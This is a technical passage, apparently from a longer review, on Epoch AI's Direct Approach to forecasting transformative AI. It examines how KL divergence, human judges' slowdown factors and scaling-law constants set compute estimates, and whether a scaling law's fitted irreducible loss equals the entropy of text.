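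Barnett and Besiroglu use a slightly more careful version, the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The judge stops as soon as the odds reach a threshold in either direction. At 90% confidence, the threshold is 9 to 1, and the judge is wrong about a tenth of the time. The average number of tokens is (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9 / KL, or 1.76/KL.

The tokens of a text depend on each other, so the derivation also assumes that language is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (one long enough sample reveals all of its statistics). Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the assumption a reasonable approximation but wondered whether it holds for texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

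The direction of the divergence also matters. A judge who reads the model's own text gathers evidence at a rate of KL(q‖p), while the loss contains KL(p‖q). The two are nearly equal when q is close to p everywhere, but they can differ greatly if the model occasionally writes something that no human would. Suppose a model produces an impossible token once in every 1,000 tokens and is otherwise perfect. Then KL(p‖q) is −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats, and by the formula the judge would need 2,300 tokens. But the judge can identify the model at the first impossible token, which appears after 1,000 tokens on average. Sempere had a related worry about models whose output is almost indistinguishable from human work apart from a few clear giveaways, such as the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures.

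### Human judges

Real judges do not know p and q. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster judge. Most games end well before move 250, so the judge usually could not identify the program from a single game, and the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

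The model of a human judge divides the evidence an ideal judge would get from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor. A judge with a factor of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. The same formula describes a judge who notices only a random 2% of the evidence and uses it perfectly.

Nobody had measured this factor. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and well-calibrated answers. In the meantime, Epoch AI polled its own staff and got a distribution with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Sempere doubted the constant itself, because judges who knew they were too slow could correct for it. He thought people also make errors by taking a piece of evidence as pointing the wrong way.

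### The compute for an indistinguishable paper

Along the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss is K C^−γ. Setting it equal to the target divergence gives

C = (K / KL)^(1/γ)

With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, K is 1,075 and 1/γ is 6.46. With the corrected 2024 constants, K is 2,709 and 1/γ is 5.61. The table applies this formula to a 10,000-token paper and odds of 10 to 1. The values were calculated from the two sets of constants and do not come from Barnett and Besiroglu's paper.

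| Slowdown factor | Divergence needed (nats per token) | FLOP, 2022 constants | FLOP, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.00023 | 1.2 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10³⁹ |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 4 × 10³⁶ | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| 53 | 0.012 | 9 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 290 | 0.067 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10²⁵ |

For an ideal judge, the correction lowers the required compute by a factor of more than 2,000, although the two fits predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla. The choice of slowdown factor matters even more, changing the required compute by eight or nine orders of magnitude between the 15th and 85th percentiles of Epoch AI's poll. The result is this sensitive because the exponent 1/γ turns every factor of 10 in the target into a factor of several hundred thousand or more in compute.

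The first row also implies an absurdly large training run. With the corrected constants, the optimum is about 10¹⁹ parameters and 7 × 10¹⁹ tokens, roughly 50 million times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on.

The length of text is another guess. Epoch AI anchored it to the average scientific paper, which it put at 8.4 pages or about 5,600 tokens, but used a wide distribution with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. With a slowdown factor of 53, text of this length would require about 10³⁴ FLOP under the 2022 constants and 6 × 10³¹ under the corrected ones.

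To represent uncertainty about the scaling law, Epoch AI drew α and β from normal distributions with a large standard deviation, 0.05. With the other constants fixed, the ideal judge's requirement is 8 × 10³⁹ FLOP if β is one standard deviation above its published value of 0.28, and 3 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP if it is one below. In a real fit, a higher β tends to come with a higher B, as it did in the 2024 correction, but independent draws don't reflect this. The page also gives A as 306, while the Chinchilla paper gives 406.4. If the model used the lower number, its requirements were too low by a factor of about 2.3, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

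### From compute to dates

In May 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive model that turned these requirements into dates for transformative AI. Epoch defined transformative AI as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Its candidate for a transformative task was automating scientific research.

The model projects how much developers will spend on their largest training runs and how much computation a dollar will buy. It multiplies these projections together and scales the result by the gains from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. The model dates transformative AI to the first year in which this product, the effective compute, exceeds the requirement. With the default inputs of 2023, the median year was 2036 and the probability of transformative AI by 2050 was 70%.

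Epoch AI wrote that the outputs were not its authors' "all-things-considered views" and might at best illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict. Barnett and Besiroglu likewise called their estimate of the required compute highly speculative.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute examined how the dates depend on the economic inputs. In 2022, the institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 89 experts made predictions over four months. Hadshar put their forecasts into Epoch AI's model and left the required compute unchanged.

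| | Epoch AI's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

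Growth in spending made the largest difference, followed by algorithmic progress. The forecasters had also directly estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% beyond its previous peak. The superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%, far below what the model produces from their inputs. They may have expected a much higher compute requirement, or doubted that a capable model would cause such growth soon after it arrived.

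Epoch AI changed the model several times in 2023 and early 2024, including raising its estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress. The latest version of the page gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and an 85% probability that it arrives by 2050. None of the listed changes concerns the scaling law, and the page still has the 2022 exponents, although Besiroglu led the work that corrected them. With the corrected constants, the model would require less compute and give even earlier dates.

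Later forecasters still compared required compute with available compute, but they estimated the requirement differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates it from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds how much AI speeds up software engineers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows as alternatives to task length.

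In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. None of the forecasting methods in their summary uses a model's loss.

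If they are right, the Direct Approach's original median of 2036 is about eight years too late, and its revised median of 2029 is close. An upper bound on the required compute would make the dates too late, but so would underestimates of spending and algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI did raise its estimates of both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the theory in the indistinguishable paper is sound.

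### Is indistinguishability a useful standard?

A system can be competent without resembling a person, as when a program plays Go extremely well in a style any expert would recognize as artificial. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore presented their estimate as a soft upper bound on the compute needed. Sempere considered the approach elegant but wanted them to state more plainly that it gives a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

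Epoch AI guessed that the upper bound would be no more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as autoregressive deep learning remained dominant. In July 2023, it began to correct for the excess by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so that 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. The fraction was a judgement, though Barnett and Besiroglu had suggested measuring the excess by calculating bounds for noughts and crosses, chess and Go and comparing them with the compute that successful programs used.

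The standard may also be too lenient. A divergence of 0.00023 nats per token adds up to 2.3 nats over a 10,000-token paper. A single token contributes that much if an expert would be certain of it and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. A model could therefore go wrong at one decisive step in nine papers out of ten, match human writing everywhere else, and still meet the target. Lowering the failure rate to 5% would require reducing the divergence to 0.051 nats per paper. With the corrected constants, this would raise the ideal judge's requirement from 5 × 10³⁹ to about 8 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

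The slowdown factor makes this problem worse. With a factor of 53, the permitted divergence is 122 nats per paper, enough for 53 such errors. A judge who misses 98% of the evidence might well miss a flaw in a proof. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be arbitrarily strong, with special tools or unlimited time, but a stronger judge has a lower slowdown factor, which raises the compute estimate back towards the first row of the table. A judge who sees only the text can't tell plausible invented measurements from real ones, so the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence is weakest for experimental science.

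The assumption still has a sound mathematical idea behind it. Pinsker's inequality implies that the rate at which a model's texts pass any yes-or-no test differs from the human rate by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over the whole text. For 0.051 nats, the maximum difference is 16 percentage points. For 2.3 nats, the formula gives more than 100 points, so it does not limit the difference at all.

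### Loss and ability in existing models

Real models are nowhere near these targets, so the practical question is how ordinary differences in loss relate to ability. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023), also from Epoch AI, compared models across five orders of magnitude of compute on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Overall scores rose fairly smoothly with scale, along an S-shaped curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and scores, across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Part of such a correlation arises because larger models tend to do better on both measures.

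Individual tasks are less regular. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), earlier researchers found that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale, while some abilities appear suddenly and some scores get worse before they get better. Loss tracks ability when the training data stay the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports this. It compared different methods of stretching a limited dataset, and the scores from all methods and model sizes fell on a single curve against validation loss. But for the harder tasks, the score was the model's loss on the correct answer, so some agreement was to be expected.

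The restriction on data matters because an average over all tokens hides which ones a model predicts well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and others on web text alone. The models trained only on web text improved steadily on general questions but stayed near chance on code and mathematics. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models with the same validation loss can score differently on MMLU and on a harder selection of BIG-Bench tasks. It proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability.

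Rare but important tokens are a serious objection to ranking two models by small differences in average loss. They are less of a problem for the strictest form of the Direct Approach, because the KL divergence includes every token and a small enough total rules out frequent failures anywhere. However, this holds only at divergences far below those of existing models.

Krajewski and colleagues also tested whether loss is a useful intermediate step in a forecast. They fitted scores on 12 benchmarks from runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Predicting accuracy directly from compute gave a mean relative error of about 2%. Predicting the loss on the correct answers first and then converting it to accuracy gave 6 to 7%, even though loss and accuracy were closely related. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the first step,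 which the second amplifies. The Direct Approach also works in two steps, but extrapolates over many more orders of magnitude.

### Training after pretraining

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then train the model further on worked examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without lowering its pretraining loss. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that OpenAI probably did not build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model. If so, OpenAI may have expected more from reinforcement learning than from a lower pretraining loss.

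A model with lower loss is not always a better starting point for further training either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of the same one-billion-parameter model pretrained with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The usual setting gave a loss of 2.609 nats. Two stronger settings gave 2.621 and 2.706, but those models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after further training. The gap between the highest and lowest loss is 0.10 nats, more than half of Chinchilla's estimated divergence.

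*The Coverage Principle* (2025) explains theoretically why loss can be a poor guide. Further training needs coverage, meaning enough probability on good answers for the model to produce some of them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts, and a reliable checker can select or reward that answer. The paper proves that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than cross-entropy, so a model can be ready for further training while its loss still looks high.

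Barnett and Besiroglu's bound still holds despite this objection, because any method that gets more ability out of the same pretrained model only reduces the compute needed. But the bound becomes looser, and the loss becomes less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

The bound is more sensitive to an error in the constant E. The formula for the required compute does not contain E, because it assumes that the divergence shrinks to zero along the fitted curve. If E exceeded the entropy of the text by its standard error of 0.03 nats, an ideal judge would need about 77 tokens to identify even an infinitely large model, and the 10,000-token target could not be reached.

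## Whether the fitted irreducible loss is the entropy of the text

The Direct Approach assumes that the fitted constant equals the entropy of human text. This question arose for language in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues added a constant to the scaling law. Two months later, the LessWrong post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compared their formula with Kaplan and colleagues' power law, which has no constant. At 10²¹ FLOP, both formulas give a loss of about 2.3 nats per token. At 10³⁰ FLOP, Kaplan's gives 0.83 and Hoffmann's gives 1.72. The long-range forecast therefore depends mostly on the constant, but entropy is only one of several things that can stop a loss from falling.

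### The case for the identification

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) states in a footnote the usual assumption that the model learns the distribution of language perfectly as the model and the dataset grow together without limit. Under this assumption, the constant term in the scaling law is the entropy of the text.

If the fitted irreducible loss is the entropy of the data, fits against model size, dataset size and compute should all give the same value for it. For small images, Henighan and colleagues' fits against dataset size and compute agreed to within half a percent. The Chinchilla formula cannot provide this check for language, because it has a single irreducible-loss term for both model size and dataset size.

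Kim, Kotha and colleagues offer a check of this kind in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. They trained models on four amounts of web text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, using three recipes: a standard one, one with much stronger regularization, and one that pools the predictions of many models. For each recipe, they estimated the lowest loss attainable with each amount of text and fitted a power law plus a constant to the four estimates. The constants ranged from 1.89 to 1.96 nats per token. Kim and colleagues point out that they should all equal the entropy of text if every recipe becomes optimal with unlimited data and compute.

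The agreement is encouraging but imprecise. Each curve fits three unknowns to only four points, and for two of the recipes those points are extrapolations to infinitely large models. Even with 1.6 billion tokens, the best recipe is roughly 0.8 nats above its constant. The spread of 0.07 nats between the recipes is almost half of Chinchilla's estimated divergence.

The constants are also of the same order as older estimates of the entropy of English. The comparison depends on the average length of a token. At four characters per token, the published Chinchilla constant is

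1.69 / (4 × ln 2) = 0.61 bits per character

The table repeats this for the corrected constant and for two other token lengths. The GPT-2 tokenizer averages 3.4 bytes per token on the Pile, and the median for news in *Uncheatable Eval* is 4.6.

| Characters per token | 1.69 nats per token | 1.82 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.72 bits per character | 0.77 bits per character |
| 4.0 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
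| 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Shannon's bounds for a reader who knows the preceding 100 letters were 0.6 and 1.3 bits, so most of these values are near his lower bound. Later estimates from human subjects are about twice as high, at 1.2 to 1.35 bits, but they are upper bounds, so they don't contradict the lower values. The subjects also had an easier task, because their 27-symbol alphabet had no capitals, digits or punctuation.

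Chinchilla itself reached 0.667 bits per byte on web pages, far below the human estimates. Human guesses therefore now give a looser upper bound on entropy than models do, although *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* holds that separating entropy from divergence requires asking humans. The older estimates show the constants are plausible but are much too rough to distinguish 1.69 from 1.82.

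### The entropy within a limited context

A model usually reads text in sequences of fixed length. It predicts the first token of a sequence from nothing, the second from one token, and so on. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy of a token given the n tokens before it. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains, the loss at each position can at best fall to the conditional entropy for the context available there. For sequences of T tokens, the lowest possible average loss is therefore

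(H₀ + H₁ + … + H_{T−1}) / T

Even a perfect model's loss therefore exceeds the entropy rate h by the average of Hₙ − h over the sequence.

In the earlier example of a source whose symbols come in runs, the entropy is 0.611 nats for the first symbol and 0.490 for every later one. A perfect model that reads ten symbols at a time has an average loss of (0.611 + 9 × 0.490)/10, or 0.502 nats. With 100 symbols at a time, the average is 0.491. The excess over 0.490 shrinks quickly because only the previous symbol helps predict the next one. In language, a name or a plot can matter thousands of words later, so the excess should shrink more slowly. If Hilberg was right that the entropy rate of language is zero, no part of the constant is entropy rate, and a perfect model's whole loss comes from its limited context.

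The identification can still hold in a weaker form despite this objection. The constant could be the conditional entropy of each token given the preceding text in the model's context window, and the reducible loss could be the divergence from the best predictor with the same window. But a model with a longer window could then reach a loss below the constant.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) generalizes the point by defining the irreducible loss as the conditional entropy of the output given the input. It divides this entropy into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it cannot. For example, giving the model a passage's author and date could lower the minimum loss without changing the passage.

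### Regularities that training misses

The constant may also include divergence that scaling does not remove. Suppose a web page contains a short document followed by its 256-bit cryptographic checksum. A fixed rule determines the checksum from the document, so its conditional entropy is zero. But cryptographers design such rules to make the results look random, and a model is very unlikely to learn one from examples. Its loss on each checksum would be 256 bits, or 177 nats, however large the model became. The fitted constant would include this loss, all of which is divergence.

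Ordinary predictors can have the same problem. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's three types of model each approached a different constant on the same news text. Kim and colleagues found that the constant also depends on the training recipe, even when the architecture is fixed. Their results with 200 million tokens are below.

| Recipe | Lowest loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Standard training, best model found | 3.75 |
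| Strong regularization, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of pooled 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| Unlimited number and size of pooled models | 3.17 |

Under the standard recipe, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss. Kim and colleagues fixed this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, after which the loss fell smoothly with model size:

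L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds changed the constant by at most 0.02. On this evidence alone, 3.43 looks like the lowest loss that any model could reach with so little text. Yet three pooled models of 300 million parameters did better.

Kim and colleagues also got below 3.43, the predicted limit for infinitely large models, with a single small model of 300 million parameters. They trained it on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by eight pooled models. Nobody would take a constant fitted for only 200 million tokens as the entropy of the text. Still, neither the clean fit nor the stability of the constant indicated that better training could reach a lower loss.

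A slowly decaying power law can also look like a constant. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that compress a language model's internal activations into a few active features and then reconstruct them. A large enough network can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible error, but their fits were much worse without a constant.

They do not fully understand why, but suspect that the activations contain parts with different amounts of structure. On random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on activations from GPT-2. At an exponent of 0.04, a thousandfold increase in size removes just 24% of the error. The error from such a component would look almost constant across a typical set of experiments, although it eventually falls to zero. This study's loss is not a cross-entropy, but language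 could also have parts that models learn this slowly.

Differences between architectures may be smaller than those between training recipes. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another for more than 6,000 saved models. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, barely changed the curves. The two designs seem to learn similar things from the same data. Their fitted irreducible losses may therefore be close, but both could be higher than the entropy of the text if the designs miss the same regularities.

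### Data mixtures, duplicates and tokenizers

Some of the variation in fitted constants is legitimate, because entropy depends on the data. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' formula, the irreducible loss depends on both the test data and the pretraining data. Of the factors they tested, the pretraining data affected their curves most. Even removing duplicates from the Pile changed the curve slightly. The tokenizer had a minor effect when they measured loss in bits per byte. These curves relate one loss to another, so they don't directly measure how much the constants change.

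The mixture of text can change the constant substantially. One fit for code has a constant of about 0.22 nats per token, compared with 1.82 for the corrected Chinchilla fit. Replacing a tenth of the test text with such code would lower the constant by roughly 0.1 × (1.82 − 0.22) = 0.16 nats, which is as large as Chinchilla's whole estimated divergence. The two studies used different tokenizers, so this figure is only illustrative, but a constant fitted to one mixture is of little use for measuring divergence on another.

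Test passages that also appear in the training data can push the loss below the entropy of newly written text. If a model has memorized passages that make up 1% of the test tokens, it predicts them almost perfectly, and its average loss falls by about 1%. At a loss near 1.82, the drop is 0.018 nats, or more than a tenth of Chinchilla's estimated divergence.

Changing the tokenizer changes the fitted irreducible loss in nats per token, but not the entropy of the text per byte. If two tokenizers give different irreducible losses per byte on the same text, at least one of those losses includes divergence or a fitting error.

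### A constant of 0.22 or zero for code

The fitted constant also depends on the formula. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public code. They measured the losses on 6.3 million tokens from a private codebase. The Chinchilla formula gave a constant of 0.2193. They then fitted the same runs with the Farseer law, a newer and more flexible formula:

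L(N, D) = exp(sN^q + S) + exp(BN^b + Q) × D^(−exp(AN^a + E))

The letters have different meanings here than in the Chinchilla formula, and E is not the irreducible loss. The first term depends only on model size. In the other term, the exponent on the data changes with model size, so large and small models can learn from additional data at different rates. With the fitted values, the loss approaches 8 × 10⁻⁷, effectively zero.

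The average error on the 117 runs was 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula and 0.82% for Farseer. This improvement is small, given that Farseer has nine fitted numbers and the Chinchilla formula has five. The forecasts for three larger runs, each using 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP, are better evidence.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Chinchilla forecast | Farseer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
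| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.254 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.256 |

The Chinchilla forecast was too high every time, by 1.7% to 3.5%. Either a constant that is too high or exponents that are too low would cause this. For the best of these models, subtracting the Chinchilla constant from the loss of 0.254 nats per token leaves a divergence of 0.035. If the constant were zero, the divergence would be the whole loss, about seven times as much.

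Luo and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a limit of zero is plausible. Almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite collection, so it has only one recorded continuation, and the empirical entropy of the next token is zero. But the entropy of the source that produced the text can still be above zero. In a record of a million fair coin tosses, almost every run of 40 tosses occurs only once, yet the next toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A model that memorized the record would predict new tosses no better than chance. The distinction matters here because Luo and colleagues measured their losses on new code.

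Programmers choose names, comments and designs that no reader could predict with certainty, so an entropy of exactly zero for code is implausible. The Farseer fit is still a good reason to distrust the supposed minimum loss of 0.2193. A larger experiment could test the two formulas directly. For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of code, the fitted Farseer formula gives a loss of about 0.22 and the Chinchilla formula about 0.24. The run would need less than a third of Chinchilla's training compute, and a somewhat larger run could reach a loss clearly below 0.2193.

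### Estimates from released models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, showed how to prove, without knowing the entropy, that part of a model's loss is divergence. They pooled the predictions of several models, trained identically except for the random seed, by averaging their log probabilities. The pooled prediction has a lower loss than the models have on average. Since its loss cannot be below the entropy, the difference must be part of the models' average divergence. For three models of 9.7 billion parameters, the average loss was 0.446 nats per byte and the pooled loss was 0.435, so at least 0.011 nats per byte of the average loss is reducible.

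The pooled models can still share errors, and measuring these shared errors requires an estimate of the entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it for two kinds of text by extrapolating the losses of publicly released models. The table gives their estimates in bits per byte, alongside the lowest losses they measured.

| Test text and context | Extrapolated constant | Lowest measured loss | Model with the lowest loss |
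|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages, up to 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.638 | Kimi-K2-Base |
| Web pages collected in August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458 | 0.481 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base |

Both are large Chinese models whose weights are public. Apart from sampling error, their measured losses are upper bounds on the conditional entropy of each text, but the extrapolated values are not guaranteed to be. If the entropy of the educational pages is the extrapolated 0.593 bits per byte, Kimi-K2-Base has a KL divergence of 0.044 bits per byte on them, or 7% of its loss.

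On the August 2026 pages, Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.491, almost a quarter lower than on the educational pages. The context was longer and the text was different, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a higher loss than Kimi on the first text, at 0.682, and a lower loss on the second.

For the August pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted 28 groups of models from five families with one shared constant. Values of the constant from 0.375 to 0.508 fitted nearly as well as the best one. DeepSeek's loss of 0.481 rules out higher values, so they capped the range there. DeepSeek's divergence could then be between zero and 0.106 bits per byte, with a best estimate of 0.024.

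The shared constant is doubtful because the families were trained on different data. A perfect model of the Pile, a dataset from 2020, would still give some wrong probabilities for web pages from 2026. Each family could have its own constant, as Henighan and colleagues' image models did when tested on ImageNet.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the uncertainty in the irreducible loss their most important limitation. One of their main conclusions is that disagreement between pooled models reveals a growing share of the divergence as the models get larger. This holds for every positive value of the irreducible loss they plotted, but at zero the trend reverses for all four public families in that comparison. The trend changes direction between about 0.21 and 0.29 bits per byte, depending on the family, so an entropy as low as the Farseer law suggests for code would overturn the conclusion.

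The models' uncertainty does not help to locate the entropy of the text, because the average entropy of a fully calibrated model's predictions equals its loss. A model is calibrated if, for example, tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that correcting the probabilities of 45 public models lowered their losses by less than 0.34%, so the models seem well calibrated.

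But a calibrated model can still miss much of the information that would improve its predictions. In the source with runs, a model that always assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't use the preceding symbol to predict the next one.

### Error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss differently. It starts from the rank of the correct token, which is the number of tokens to which the model gave a higher probability. A rank of 0 means that the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

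Let p_e be the fraction of positions at which the correct token has rank e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct token at those positions. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so grouping the positions by rank gives

L = −Σ p_e ln Q_e

The numbers Q_e need not sum to one. Let C be their sum and q_e = Q_e/C. Then

L = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln (p_e/q_e) − ln C

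Yan, Wei and colleagues call the entropy of the ranks error-entropy. They define self-alignment as the KL divergence between p_e and q_e, and confidence as ln C. The loss falls as confidence grows. They propose that only error-entropy follows a scaling law.

Both this identity and the decomposition into source entropy and divergence are exact. The example below compares them on the source with runs. One model uses the true probabilities given the preceding symbol, and the other always assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. All values are in nats.

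| | Knows the runs | Ignores the past |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.490 | 0.611 |
| Source entropy | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| KL divergence from the source | 0 | 0.121 |
| Error-entropy | 0.514 | 0.611 |
| Self-alignment | 0.001 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.024 | 0 |

Both decompositions add up to the loss in each column, apart from rounding. They are consistent because they divide the same total by different criteria. Error-entropy, self-alignment and confidence can be measured without knowing the true distribution, so they cannot show how far a model is from it. For example, the model that ignores the past has a self-alignment of exactly zero but a divergence of 0.121 nats from the source.

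Yan, Wei and colleagues tested 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families on Wikipedia, web text and GitHub code to find out which quantities scale with model size. They plotted each quantity against model size on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation the line explains, for all the models together.

| Test text | Cross-entropy | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
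|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Web text | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Error-entropy fitted slightly better than cross-entropy overall, but not within every model family. On web text, cross-entropy fitted better for both Pythia and GPT-2. Self-alignment had an R² of at least 0.85 for Qwen on all three texts, so it changed quite regularly with size in that family. A low R² also does not show that a quantity is random, because confidence would have an R² close to zero if it were the same for every model apart from tiny measurement errors.

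A more serious problem is that the straight lines have no constant term. Error-entropy can reach zero only if the correct token always has the same rank. For a good model, that rank would have to be first, which is impossible when the text is uncertain. In the example, even the perfect model has an error-entropy of 0.514 nats. A pure power law for error-entropy must therefore fail eventually, like Kaplan and colleagues' pure power law for the total loss.

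Yan, Wei and colleagues use their result to explain why the loss falls more slowly for very large models. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but less in large ones, so the parts that do not scale make up a larger share. A positive source entropy would also make the loss level off. A fair comparison would fit cross-entropy and error-entropy each with a constant term and test the forecasts on larger models.

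They also argue that if a model's probabilities represented the one true distribution of language, different models would give the same probabilities. But the usual decomposition does not assume that any existing model has reached the true distribution. Models that fall short of it in different ways will disagree, and the KL divergence partly measures that disagreement.

### Experiments that could decide the matter

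For real text, a proposed entropy is easier to refute than to confirm. If a model reliably gets a loss below the proposed value on new text from the same source, with the same context, the value is too high. If no model does, the value may be right, or nobody may have trained a good enough model.

Artificial sources allow a test in both directions because their entropy is known. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points joined by 53,292 links. At a point with k links, the walker chooses each with probability 1/k, so the next step has an entropy of ln k. Averaged over a long walk, this comes to about 2.6 nats per step. They also show that a learner who simply counts the observed steps has an expected loss of approximately

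L = E + B/D

where E is exactly the entropy. For this learner, the identification is a theorem. A transformer could be tested by fitting its constant to small training runs and comparing the result with 2.6 nats. The fit must extrapolate both model size and data, since a curve with either one fixed can level off above the entropy.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained models on text generated by other language models, including transformers with one, two and four layers. The entropy of such text is the generating model's average loss on its own output, with the same context and sampling settings. Someone could fit a constant to the losses of new models without looking at this entropy, then compare the two. Earlier experiments with known sources by Liu, Xie and colleagues show that the loss of trained networks can come very close to the entropy, although their networks filled in hidden words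 rather than predicting the next one.

A useful series of tests would make the source harder to model in known ways, for example by adding dependencies longer than the context window or rules that are difficult to learn. The tests would show which changes raise the fitted constant above the entropy, and whether the curve shows any sign when this happens. If the constant matched the entropy in every test, that would make it more credible that the two also match for human text. It would not prove it, because human text may contain regularities unlike any in the tests.

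Appending random tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested, provides a partial test on real text. If every passage of 900 tokens is followed by 100 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000, the random tokens add 100 × ln 32,000, or 1,037 nats, to the entropy of each passage. A reliable fitting method should recover this increase from small runs. The test would detect errors in the extrapolation, but not regularities in the original 900 tokens that every model misses, because those would raise the fitted constant equally with and without the random tokens.

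## Why the divergence falls as a power law

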